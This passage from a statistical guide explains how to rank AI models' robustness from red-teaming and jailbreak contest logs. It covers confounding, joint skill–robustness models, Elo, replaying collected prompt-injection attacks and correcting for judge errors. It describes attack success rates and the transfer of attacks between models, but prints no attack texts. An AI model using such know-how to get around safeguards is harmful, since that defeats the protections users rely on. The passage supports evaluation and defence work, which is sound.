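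The analyst can also calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a hidden trait is a times as common among one model's attackers as among the other's, and makes success b times as likely. It can then change the ratio between the two success rates by a factor of at most

ab / (a + b − 1).

In the opening example, expertise is eight times as common among Aspen's attackers and makes success five times as likely. This difference in expertise could change the ratio by a factor of up to 40/12, or about 3.3, which is more than enough to reverse Aspen's twofold disadvantage.

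Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the *E-value* in 2017 to summarise this calculation in one number. It is the smallest strength that a trait would need in both respects, with a equal to b, to explain away a ratio R between two rates:

E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

After the correction for expertise, Beech's success rate is 1.5 times Aspen's, which gives an E-value of 2.4. Another trait could explain all of the remaining difference if it were 2.4 times as common among Beech's attackers as among Aspen's and made success 2.4 times as likely. Analysts should also report the E-value for the lower end of the confidence interval, which would be smaller.

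*Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring* (Scharfstein and Robins, 2002) adjusts the survival curve for people's recorded reasons for quitting, then shows how the result would change if unrecorded reasons also mattered. A competition analyst could do the same by first weighting the curve and then varying γ, the assumed ratio of the leavers' hazard to the stayers'.

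Anyone can calculate the E-value for an existing leaderboard from the published rates alone. For the 17-fold gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition, it is about 33, a far stronger association than any confounder is likely to have. For the 1.3-fold gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is only 1.9. Those two models could be equally robust and still show that gap if all of Haiku's attackers knew a trick that doubled their chances of success and only half of Sonnet's did.

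## Separating attackers' skill and task difficulty from robustness

Weighting can only use traits that the log records, and logs usually contain only indirect evidence of skill. For example, someone who breaks most of the models they try is probably skilled, and a model that holds out against such people is probably robust. A *joint model* uses this evidence to estimate attackers' skill, AI models' robustness and scenarios' difficulty together.

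### One equation for attacker, model and scenario

The simplest joint model is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = attacker's skill − model's robustness − scenario's difficulty,

where p is the chance that an attempt produces a break. The left side is the *log-odds* of a break. A 50% chance means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and a 20% chance means odds of 1/4 and log-odds of −1.39.

Suppose Dana attacks two more invented models, Holly and Yew, on the same scenario. Her chance per attempt is 20% against Holly and 50% against Yew, so her odds are 1/4 and 1, and Holly's robustness is higher by ln 4 = 1.39. Dana's skill and the scenario's difficulty cancel out of this difference. Farid has attacked only Yew, with a 10% chance, or odds of 1/9. The equation gives him odds of 1/36 against Holly, or a 2.7% chance.

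The same applies to scenario difficulty. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products and six types of attack, with a third of the product-attack combinations missing. One weak product faced only easy attacks, and the best product faced mostly hard ones. A ranking by average success had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, while a joint model recovered the order exactly. The test strongly favoured the joint model, because Kang generated the data from the same kind of model.

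### Models that nobody links

Gita and Hugo attack only a third model, Juniper, which nobody else attacks. Each succeeds 20% of the time. They could be experts facing a strong model or beginners facing a weak one. Adding 2 to their skill and 2 to Juniper's robustness leaves every predicted chance the same, so however many more times they attack Juniper, the results can't show whether it ranks above or below Holly. Other kinds of ratings have the same limit. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which rates separate sets of contestants, warns that ratings from different sets can't simply be subtracted.

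A few attempts by Dana on Juniper would connect the two groups, but a comparison that depends on one person would be imprecise. If she had made ten attempts on each of Holly and Yew, and had broken Holly twice and Yew five times, the odds ratio for breaking Yew relative to Holly would be 4, with a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 29. Data from people who attack only one of the two models would do little to narrow that interval.

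Organisers can create stronger links in advance. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), students who sat different exams had all answered a pre-test, which put both groups on one scale. A contest could similarly start every newcomer on the same model. *IH-Challenge* (2026) studied how well models prioritise the right instructions, and had 127 paid red-teamers each attack ten combinations of system and task type. Their success rate was 36.2% against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against a retrained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained version. The study compares plain rates, but its design would also suit a joint model.

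An outside measure of attackers' skill can also serve as a link. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) uses language models as attackers and predicts their success from the gap between the attacker's and the target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Human participants rarely have a comparable score.

### Attackers with short records

Most people in a contest make few attempts on any one target, which makes their skill hard to estimate. If every attacker is given a separate, unrestricted skill, someone who succeeds on a single attempt and leaves gets an infinite estimate. The comparison of models is also biased. When each person makes one attempt on each of two models, the estimated gap in log-odds approaches twice the true gap as more people take part.

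Analysts therefore usually treat skills as *random effects*. They assume that skills follow a bell curve around the crowd's average and estimate its variance, σ², from the data. Each person's estimate then lies between their own record and the average. The weight on their own record is roughly

σ² / (σ² + s²),

where s² is the sampling variance of that record in log-odds. Suppose the typical attacker has a 10% chance and σ² is 1. Someone with two breaks in four attempts has an s² of 1, so the estimate lies halfway between log-odds of −2.2 and 0, at a chance of 25%. Someone with 50 breaks in 100 attempts has the same raw rate but a much smaller s² of 0.04, and gets an estimate of 48%.

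This approach also works when people stop at their first break, provided that the statistical model is correct, because the decision to stop depends only on results already in the log. It works less well when people choose targets according to their skill. Each attacker of Aspen or Beech made one attempt on one model, so no attacker's results link the two. A joint model with random effects would reproduce the misleading raw order and show Aspen as easier to break. The analyst would have to add expertise to the equation for skill, which again requires recorded traits.

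Two recent studies of attacks use related statistical models, though neither estimates the skill of individual people. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) analyses 20,812 simulated attacks, with random effects for the target model, the template and the area of risk. The random effects pull the estimates for target models towards their average, which does little harm because the paper is mainly about the wording of the instructions given to red-teamers. In a ranking, they would move a rarely attacked model towards the middle, so an organiser may prefer to estimate each model's robustness without them.

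Robustness in log-odds also has to be converted back into a probability that readers can interpret. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) fits a logistic regression that adjusts for the scenario's domain and the judge, then standardises each model's predicted probability to the mix of all logged attacks. For a contest, standardising to the mix of attackers is usually better than standardising to the mix of attempts.

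Fitting a joint model requires knowing which rows belong to the same person. The data behind *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* include an anonymous number for each participant, which is enough to link that person's rows.

### Item response theory, Bradley–Terry and Elo

The equation comes from educational testing, where *item response theory* models the chance that a student answers a question correctly from the student's ability and the question's difficulty. In a red-teaming contest, attackers are the students and each combination of model and scenario is a question. The *Bradley–Terry model* applies the same formula to games, where the log-odds that one player beats another equal the difference between their strengths. If each attack is treated as a game, a break counts as a win for the attacker.

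The basic equation assumes that all attackers would rank the models in the same order. Fir and Hazel violate this, because skilled attackers find Hazel easier and unskilled ones find Fir easier. A common extension, the *two-parameter model*, allows for such cases:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a(θ − b).

Here θ is skill, b is the difficulty of the target, and a is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. The gap in log-odds between skilled and unskilled attackers is 1.85 against Fir and 3.66 against Hazel, so Hazel's discrimination is about twice as high. An attacker with about a 10% chance of success against Fir would have the same chance against Hazel. Attackers more skilled than that would succeed more often against Hazel than against Fir, and less skilled attackers would succeed less often.

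Most item response studies of AI safety have no human attackers. They treat the AI models as students and a fixed list of prompts as questions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this for 192 models and eight benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. But the estimates were unstable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted two halves of the models separately, one benchmark's 25 most discriminating prompts in the first half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second. Assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised this to 68%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data these methods were designed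 for.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that no single safety score could summarise the benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models and three explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Gray Swan's 2025 leaderboard combined direct and indirect attacks, and a model's robustness to one may similarly be a poor predictor of its robustness to the other. An analyst can estimate robustness to each separately and check whether the models' ranking changes.

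*Elo*, the rating system used in chess, updates Bradley–Terry strengths after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far ratings can move after each game. The final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose K is 32 and everyone starts at 1,000, including a strong new attacker. If she breaks a model rated 1,000 in her first game, the formula gives her a 50% chance of winning, so the model loses 16 points. If she has already reached 1,300 by breaking other models, the formula gives her an 85% chance, and the same break lowers the model's rating by only 5 points. Two equally robust models can therefore get different ratings because she attacked one before the other. Later results also count for more, so a model can gain points just because its weaker attackers came last.

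Fitting all results at once removes the dependence on order. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that switching from Elo updates to such a fit, using the Bradley–Terry model, made the ratings on its leaderboard significantly more stable. The ratings come from people's votes for the better of two models' answers.

A ranking fitted to all results can still depend on which attackers chose which models. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves that when all players are equally likely to meet, the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by average win rate, given enough games. The model therefore changes the order only when pairings are uneven. But with uneven pairings, the ranking can be wrong even after an unlimited number of games if strengths don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Contest logs have uneven pairings, which makes a joint model more useful but also makes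 its ranking depend more on its assumptions.

### RedTeam Arena

In 2024, LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, applied a joint rating to jailbreaking in *RedTeam Arena*, a game in which players tried to make a model say a forbidden phrase. According to its README, the site picked the model and the phrase at random and gave the player 60 seconds.

The rating treated each round as a game between the player and a combination of model and phrase. The log-odds of the player winning were the player's score minus the model's score minus the phrase's score, where the scores measured skill, robustness and difficulty respectively. 20 models and 50 phrases need only 70 scores this way, whereas ordinary Elo would need 1,000, one for each combination. Separate scores could also show whether a model was robust or had only been given difficult phrases.

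RedTeam Arena updated the scores after each round. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, give this online method and a version that fits all rounds together. They note that the online scores never converge to fixed values, which they call both a benefit and a drawback. The continued movement helps track players who improve, but it adds noise to the scores of models that don't change.

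The published definition counts a round as a win for the player "if the player won (or forfeited)", which may be a mistake. If the site scored forfeits this way, a model that made people give up would have looked weak. LMSYS also regarded models that gave in easily as more controllable rather than worse, so it did not intend a low score to mean that a model was unsafe.

LMSYS promised to release the data after a short delay for responsible disclosure. *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform*, a later copy of the announcement published by Arena, which now runs Chatbot Arena, repeats the promise but doesn't report a release. As of December 2026, the data do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't use them to refit the scores or test the equation.

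### Why the hazard falls when nothing changes

In the mixed crowd where half the attackers have a 50% chance on each attempt and half have a 5% chance, the hazard falls quickly, even though nobody learns or tires and the model stays the same:

| Failures so far | Skilled share of those still trying | Chance of a break on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 34% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 13% | 10.7% |
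| 5 | 4% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 5.1% |

After one failure, half of the skilled attackers and 95% of the unskilled ones remain. The hazard is therefore (0.5 × 50% + 0.95 × 5%) / (0.5 + 0.95) = 20.5%. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model becomes more suspicious with each attempt, or that attackers run out of ideas after five tries.

Skill usually varies continuously rather than in two groups. If attackers' chances follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the hazard after k failures is

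h = α / (α + β + k).

This is the *beta-geometric* model. With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the hazard starts at 10%, falls to 5% after five failures and reaches 2% after 20. Under this model, 1/h rises by the same amount with each failure, so an analyst can test the model by plotting 1/h against k and checking for a straight line.

For effort in hours, the usual choice is *gamma frailty*. Each attacker's hazard is Z · h₀(t), where Z follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of θ. The hazard among those still trying is then

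h(t) = h₀(t) / (1 + θH₀(t)),

where H₀(t) is the sum of h₀ up to time t.

Frailty also makes models look more alike over time. Suppose the average attacker's hazard is 0.1 per hour against one model and 0.2 against another, and θ is 1. The ratio of the observed hazards starts at 2 but falls to 1.33 after ten hours, because strong attackers succeed against the weaker model sooner and leave. For any individual attacker, the ratio is still 2. A Cox model that ignores frailty would estimate a ratio in between, depending on how long people kept trying.

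First breaks on a single target can't show whether attackers differ or whether each person's chance of success falls with repeated attempts, since both can produce the same curve. Results on other targets can help. If people who failed five times against Holly also do badly on their first attempts against other models, they were probably weak from the start. If they do as well as everyone else, their general skill doesn't explain the fall. Adding a random effect for each attacker to the discrete hazard model formalizes this comparison. The terms αₙ then describe how the same person's chance changes from one attempt to the next.

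### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The hazard falls in the same way when attackers are equally skilled but tasks differ in difficulty. If each attempt has a 50% chance of a break in half the scenarios and a 5% chance in the other half, the easy scenarios break first, and the table above applies to the scenarios that remain.

Automated attacks show this most clearly, because a program can try every request thousands of times. Feng and colleagues assumed that requests' chances of success follow a beta distribution, which implies a power law with a fixed exponent. Biroli (2026) disputes this in *Escaping Alignment*. When he tried random variations of each request, the exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. He instead assumes that the logarithm of a request's chance of success follows a bell curve, which makes the exponent rise gradually.

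Biroli fitted both laws to at most 100 variations per request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations. On two Qwen models, his law's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta law. The evidence is better for the larger model, where the two laws' predictions diverge within a few hundred attempts. On the smaller model, they diverge only when fewer than 0.1% of requests remain unbroken, which is less than half a request in a set of 400.

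That tail is misleading for a reason that Biroli explains himself. For a set of P requests, the share unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over all P. Once N is large enough to break nearly all of them, only the hardest request matters, and the share falls exponentially as

(1 − p_min)ᴺ / P.

A plot of the results then drops steeply because the set has run out of hard requests, not because the model's resistance has collapsed. Other researchers had reported such a drop as a property of the attack. Biroli took random subsets of his requests and found that the drop came later in larger subsets, which supports his explanation. Which request is hardest also depends on the judge. For the smaller Qwen model, the drop began after about 100 attempts under one judge, but the fitted law placed it at about 20,000 under a stricter one.

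Contests have far fewer tasks. The 2026 prompt injection competition had 37 scenarios, so each one makes up 2.7% of the curve. An organiser can report which scenarios survived, but the shape of the curve's last few percent doesn't show how the model would do on other hard scenarios.

Requests that no attempt breaks have to stay in the analysis as censored records. In Biroli's analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out requests with too few breaks to fit individually raised the estimated chance that an attempt breaks a typical request from about 6% to 13%.

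How much requests vary in difficulty can matter as much as how difficult a typical request is. Based on Biroli's fitted values, an attack on a typical request has about a 6% chance of success against Llama 3.1 8B and 5% against Gemma 2 9B. After 100 attempts, however, attacks would still have failed on about 14% of requests for Llama and only about 4% for Gemma, because difficulty varies much more across requests for Llama. These figures don't show which model is more robust, since Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack separately for each one.

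### Learning during the contest

A joint model with one fixed skill per attacker assumes that nobody improves. Learning raises the hazard, while the departure of skilled attackers lowers it, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose half the attackers have a 60% chance of success on their first attempt and half have a 20% chance, for an average of 40%. After one failure, a third of the remaining attackers come from the stronger group, so without learning the hazard would be 33%. If the weaker attackers learn enough from failing to raise their chance to 30%, the hazard is 40% again, and it looks constant in the log even though both the mix of attackers and their skills have changed.

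Ignoring attackers' learning is especially unfair to models that join late, as o3 and GPT-5.1 did. If everyone's odds of success double halfway through a contest, a fixed skill estimate reflects each attacker's average over the whole contest, so a model that appears only in the second half faces attackers who are better than their estimates. Its odds of being broken would look about 1.4 times as high as they should, compared with models that people attacked equally in both halves.

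When attackers improve with practice, analysts usually let skill grow in the model, for example by adding a term γ · ln(1 + number of earlier attempts). The date may need its own term, because a template posted in a chat room can help everyone at once. Analysts can separate the effects of practice and date only if people start on different days or practise at different rates.

Automated attackers can also learn during a test. In one experiment in *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model worked through ten tasks, carrying lessons from one to the next and choosing its own next target. The researchers ran each attacker three times from independent starting points, so each attacker's 30 results form three clusters rather than 30 separate trials.

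### Testing the equation

An analyst can check a joint model by hiding part of the log and testing how well the joint model predicts it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compares item response models this way, using five random splits of 81 AI models' responses to the HarmBench benchmark. For a contest, hiding all of a person's attempts on one AI model is a harder and more relevant test than hiding scattered attempts, because a ranking depends on predicting how people would have done against AI models they didn't attack.

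The same study also tests for *differential item functioning*, where equally able members of two groups have different chances of answering the same question correctly. In a contest, the groups could be people who use scripts and people who type by hand. If equally skilled members of both groups did equally well against Holly but not against Yew, no single robustness score would describe Yew for both groups. *Person-fit* statistics provide a similar check on individuals, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use them to find AI models that fail easy items and pass hard ones. An attacker with that pattern may be using someone else's template.

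Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry formula on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis and 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. For most of them, they estimated ratings from half the games and added these as extra variables to a Bradley–Terry model of the other half. If the formula were right, the extra variables would not improve the fit, but they did, and the tests rejected the formula on all eight datasets. Yet on six of the eight, Elo and similar single-score systems predicted results better than more flexible ones, because most players had too few games to support a more complicated model. With enough data, a test will reject almost any simple formula, so the size of the errors matters more than the p-value. The most useful check for a robustness ranking is to let discrimination vary or skill grow with practice and see whether the AI models change places.

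## Replaying the collected attacks and checking the verdicts

A joint model predicts how attackers would have done against models they never tried. An organiser can also test those models directly with a *transfer replay*, which means collecting attacks that worked during the contest, running the same set on every model and comparing the success rates. Every model then faces the same number of attacks, however unevenly the crowd spread its effort.

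Replay works best when an attack is a fixed text. In the 2026 prompt injection competition, the attacker filled one slot in a prepared conversation and the agent then had a single turn, so the same text can be replayed against any other model. In a long conversation, the attacker's fifth message responds to the model's fourth reply and may make no sense if another model replies differently.

Gray Swan built replay sets from both of its contests. For the first, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers removed doubtful attacks with a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario. This gave 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so the 22 models contributed almost equally. They ran the set on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. One attack per scenario broke the models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on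 the model, and ten attacks broke most models in close to 100%. After about ten attacks, the share of scenarios broken therefore no longer distinguishes the models, even when they all face the same set.

### The 2026 replay

For the second contest, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks per combination, which gave 2,679. They ran each attack once on the 13 original models and on two additions, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. These are some of the results:

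| Model | Attacks that worked | Attacks it contributed to the set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | 0 |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | 30% | 211 |
| Kimi K2 without reasoning | 35% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 344 |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% | 315 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% | 276 |

The rates are much higher than in the contest because every attack had already worked at least once. Opus 4.5 is still the most robust, and its 18-fold lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is about the same as in the contest. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last in the contest at 8.5%, now looks better than Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL. The two-point gap between Nova and Qwen3 VL could easily be chance, but the six-point gap between Gemini and Nova is harder to attribute to chance, at least if the attacks are independent.

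The mix of attacks may explain part of Gemini's improvement. Computer use was its weakest setting in the contest, and only 230 of the 2,679 attacks are of that type. (The models without image support skipped those and faced the other 2,449.) The limit of nine also cut Gemini's roughly 1,670 breaks to 344, so attacks that participants had reused many times counted for less.

### Where the attacks came from

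Attacks that had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier, Qwen3 VL or Nova 2 Lite made up 45% of the set, while those that had broken Opus 4.5 made up 1.6%. Attacks that work on weak models rarely work on strong ones. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Since simple tricks are enough to break a weak model, a set drawn mostly from weak models makes strong models look more robust than they are.

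A second bias works against the models that supplied attacks. Dziemian and colleagues did not exclude a model's own attacks from its replay, so each original model also faced attacks that were in the set because they had succeeded against it. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which are developed on the target itself, from transfer attacks, which are developed elsewhere, and treat them as different threat model conditions. A replay rate mixes the two types in proportions that differ from model to model.

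This bias matters a good deal for Opus 4.5. Its 2.5% corresponds to about 67 successes, and at least half of its own 44 attacks worked again, so they account for at least 22 of these. Without its own attacks, its rate would be at most 1.7%. Gemini 3 Pro contributed no attacks, which makes its 16% look better next to the 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 of the older model's own attacks had worked again, removing them would only lower its rate to 37%, so most of the improvement on this set is real. For Kimi K2, the bias works against the version with reasoning, which still did better.

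An analyst can reweight the results by source. Suppose three more invented models, Ash, Linden and Poplar, contributed 20, 60 and 120 attacks.

| Source of the attacks | Worked on Ash | Worked on Linden | Worked on Poplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash (20) | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| Linden (60) | 3 (5%) | 36 (60%) | 24 (40%) |
| Poplar (120) | 0 (0%) | 48 (40%) | 72 (60%) |
| *All 200 attacks pooled* | 6.5% | 50% | 54% |
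| *Equal weight for each source* | 18% | 60% | 53% |
| *Equal weight, own attacks left out* | 2.5% | 60% | 50% |

Linden and Poplar are each vulnerable to 60% of the attacks collected against that model and 40% of those collected against the other. Poplar ranks last in the pooled rates only because the pool has twice as many attacks collected against Poplar as against Linden. If each model's set of attacks gets equal weight, Linden ranks last, because the attacks collected against Ash work better on Linden than on Poplar.

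Leaving out each model's own attacks means that the models are tested on different attacks, since Linden faces Poplar's and Poplar faces Linden's. The cleanest comparison of two models uses only attacks from third models. Here that leaves Ash's 20 attacks, of which 16 succeeded against one model and 12 against the other. That is too few attacks to show which model is more robust. In the 2026 set, 11 sources would remain for any pair.

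The choice of weights again determines what the rate estimates. Pooled rates estimate the success of an attacker who picks at random from the contest's attacks. Equal weights give more influence to the attacks that beat strong models, and would raise the rate for Opus 4.5 to at least 5%. A well-informed attacker would start with those attacks, so the results for the 44 attacks from Opus may be the most relevant, although they are also among the least precise.

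If skilled people avoided a model, attacks on its particular weaknesses are missing from the set, and no weighting can supply them. Nobody adapts the attacks during a replay either, so one written around one model's formatting may fail on another even if a one-line change would make it work. Gray Swan also gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on the open ones, so a future model may do well in a replay because its developer trained it on some of the same attacks.

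### Running the same attack twice

Many of the attacks failed on a rerun against the model they had originally broken, partly because the set contains lucky successes. If the chance of success p varies from attack to attack, the expected success rate on a rerun is

average of p² ÷ average of p.

At least half of the successful attacks on Opus 4.5 worked again when replayed. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance, only 0.5% of those successes would have worked again. We would see the actual result if about 1% of attempts had a 50% chance and the rest had none. The low contest rate for Opus therefore reflects a few fairly reliable attacks among thousands that had no chance. If the attackers had shared those few, the rate could have been much higher.

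One run per attack is enough to estimate an average over thousands of attacks, but it gives little information about any single attack. Gray Swan published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had not worked on any closed model, but an attack with a 10% chance of success on each of the contest's nine closed models would fail on all nine 39% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues recommend running each attack several times and bootstrapping the results. The bootstrap should draw whole scenarios or families of attacks, since the set includes one family of 63 near-copies.

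### When the judge is wrong

A rerun can also fail because the original "break" never happened and the judge made a mistake. Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real breaks that the judge recognises, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as breaks. The expected observed rate is then

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

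A small false positive rate can overwhelm the result for a robust model:

| True rate | Observed if the judge misses nothing but has a 0.5% FPR | Observed if the judge misses a quarter of breaks but has no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 8.5% | 9.0% | 6.4% |

If the judge has a 0.5% false positive rate, a model with a true break rate of 0.5% appears twice as easy to break as it is, and the 17-fold gap between true rates of 0.5% and 8.5% shrinks to ninefold. If the judge also misses some breaks, the ratios between models stay the same as long as it misses the same share on every model.

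False positives distort a measure even more when it needs only one success. If a model were impossible to break, a judge with a 0.5% false positive rate would still record a break for 39% of the attackers who made 100 attempts each, and every drop in the survival curve would be a judge error.

In the 2026 contest, the judge scored only the attempts that participants submitted. If they submitted a quarter of their 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, a 2% false positive rate per submission would be enough to produce all of its roughly 60 breaks. False positives are unlikely to explain all of them, however. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, a break had to pass both a program that checked the action and a language model that scored the reply, and Opus took the harmful action in only about 250 attempts. If the language model had wrongly passed one in twenty of the replies that gave the attack away, about ten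 of the 60 breaks would be false. At least half of the attacks on Opus also worked again when rerun, and random judging errors would rarely repeat. Reruns would not reveal an error that the judge makes every time, though. A reply had to score above 7 out of 10 on every criterion, and the organisers had not tuned that threshold on this contest's data.

The 2025 contest allowed appeals to human experts, but these correct errors in only one direction, because nobody has a reason to appeal a mistake in their own favour.

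### Judges that err more on some models

Judge errors distort the gaps in a ranking when they are equal across models, and can change its order when they are not. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The observed rates are 46% and 60%, which imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Reporting the judge's accuracy for each system would not have revealed the problem, because it was the same for both. They also mention a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

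Timm and colleagues published error rates by model for FAR.AI's leaderboard. Their evaluator gives each response three automated scores, for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counts an attack as successful only if all three pass a threshold. Five red-teamers labelled 600 responses by hand. When two of them labelled the same response, they generally agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

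| Model | False positives (95% interval) | Missed breaks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 (0–3.7%) | no breaks in the sample |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 (0.6–7.0%) | no breaks in the sample |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (1.8–11.2%) | 21 of 85 (16.8–34.8%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (0.8–10.2%) | 37 of 161 (17.2–30.1%) |

The false positive rates range from 0% to 4.6%, which suggests that the evaluator wrongly flags some models' responses more often than others', but the intervals overlap. Timm and colleagues also sampled responses at random for Claude and GPT, but balanced flagged and unflagged responses for Gemini and Grok. Balancing changes the error rates. In Gemini's sample, 64 of the 68 flagged responses and 21 of the 104 unflagged ones were real breaks. If the evaluator flags only 10% of Gemini's responses in normal use, the same proportions give a false positive rate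 of 0.8% instead of 4.6%, and the evaluator misses 66% of breaks instead of 25%.

There is stronger evidence that the evaluator's error rate varies by subject. It missed 33% of the breaks in biology and 11% in cyber, so a model that people attacked mostly on biology would look more robust than it is.

Human labels are uncertain too. The first round of labelling found five breaks for GPT-5.5, all of which the evaluator had missed. After a blind second look, the reviewers decided none of the five was a break. They rechecked only the 84 cases where evaluator and human disagreed, so the review could only remove errors, and the final rates are probably somewhat low.

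Timm and colleagues conclude that these errors do not affect the comparison between models. False positives can't explain the universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, since each had to succeed on at least 54 of 72 requests. Missed breaks are more of a concern, because at the overall error rates an attack has to work on about 98% of requests for the evaluator to count it as working on 75%. If the misses are independent, an attack that works 90% of the time would pass the final stage only about one time in six. The evaluator's miss rate on Claude and GPT models is unknown, because the sample contained no breaks of those models. A large gap between the two pairs of models is still the most plausible reading, but the failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT models is a weaker result than it appears.

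A larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), collected 6,642 human labels for responses by four open models under five kinds of attack. An automated judge had flagged all of these responses as harmful. By the paper's counts, humans agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. Four other judges, tested on a balanced subset, did little better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied with the model and the attack. They would score higher on an ordinary mix of responses, because these were hard cases that another judge had already flagged. Because the audit covered only flagged responses, it also can't measure how many successful attacks the first judge missed.

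### Correcting the observed rate

If the judge's error rates are known, solving the equation for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from medical screening:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The formula requires the TPR to exceed the FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. With an FPR of 0.5% and a TPR of 100%, it corrects an observed rate of 1.0% to the true rate of 0.5%. If the result is negative, either the estimated FPR is too high for these responses or the observed rate is low by chance.

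The error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance that allows for this:

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

Here r is the observed rate in n judged responses, α is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled non-breaks and breaks. For a robust model, α is close to zero and the middle term can easily dominate. With an FPR of 0.5% and 100 labelled non-breaks, that term alone gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than the rate the analyst wants to measure. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 5,000 labels.

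Estimating one pair of error rates and using it for every model saves labels, but it can exaggerate false differences between models. Suppose two models both have a true break rate of 2% and the judge detects 80% of breaks on each, but its false positive rate (FPR) is 1% on one model and 3% on the other. The observed rates are 2.6% and 4.5%. Correcting both with the average FPR of 2% gives 0.7% and 3.3%, which widens the false gap from less than twofold to more than fourfold.

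*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction magnifies such mismatches by 1/(TPR − FPR), which is large for a poor judge. In a test on biology exam questions, TPR − FPR for one judge was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. A shared correction in this study ranked the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler advises measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing a correction, and warns that close comparisons can still be unreliable even when the judge's measured performance differs little between models.

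For the most robust models in a contest, an easier way to deal with false positives is to have humans check every recorded break. For Opus 4.5, that would mean reading about 60 transcripts. Checking for missed breaks requires a random sample of the attempts that the judge rejected and of those that participants never submitted. The sample would have to be large, because real breaks are probably rare among these attempts.

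## Assigning attackers to models at random

An organiser can assign attackers to models at random instead of letting them choose their targets and correcting the log afterwards with weights, joint models or replays. If a coin toss had sent each of the 2,000 people in the earlier example to Aspen or Beech, each model would have drawn about 450 experts and 550 novices, and the raw success rates would have been close to the corrected rates of 5.6% and 8.4%. Random assignment also balances traits that nobody recorded, such as professional training or a private collection of templates, which weighting cannot do.

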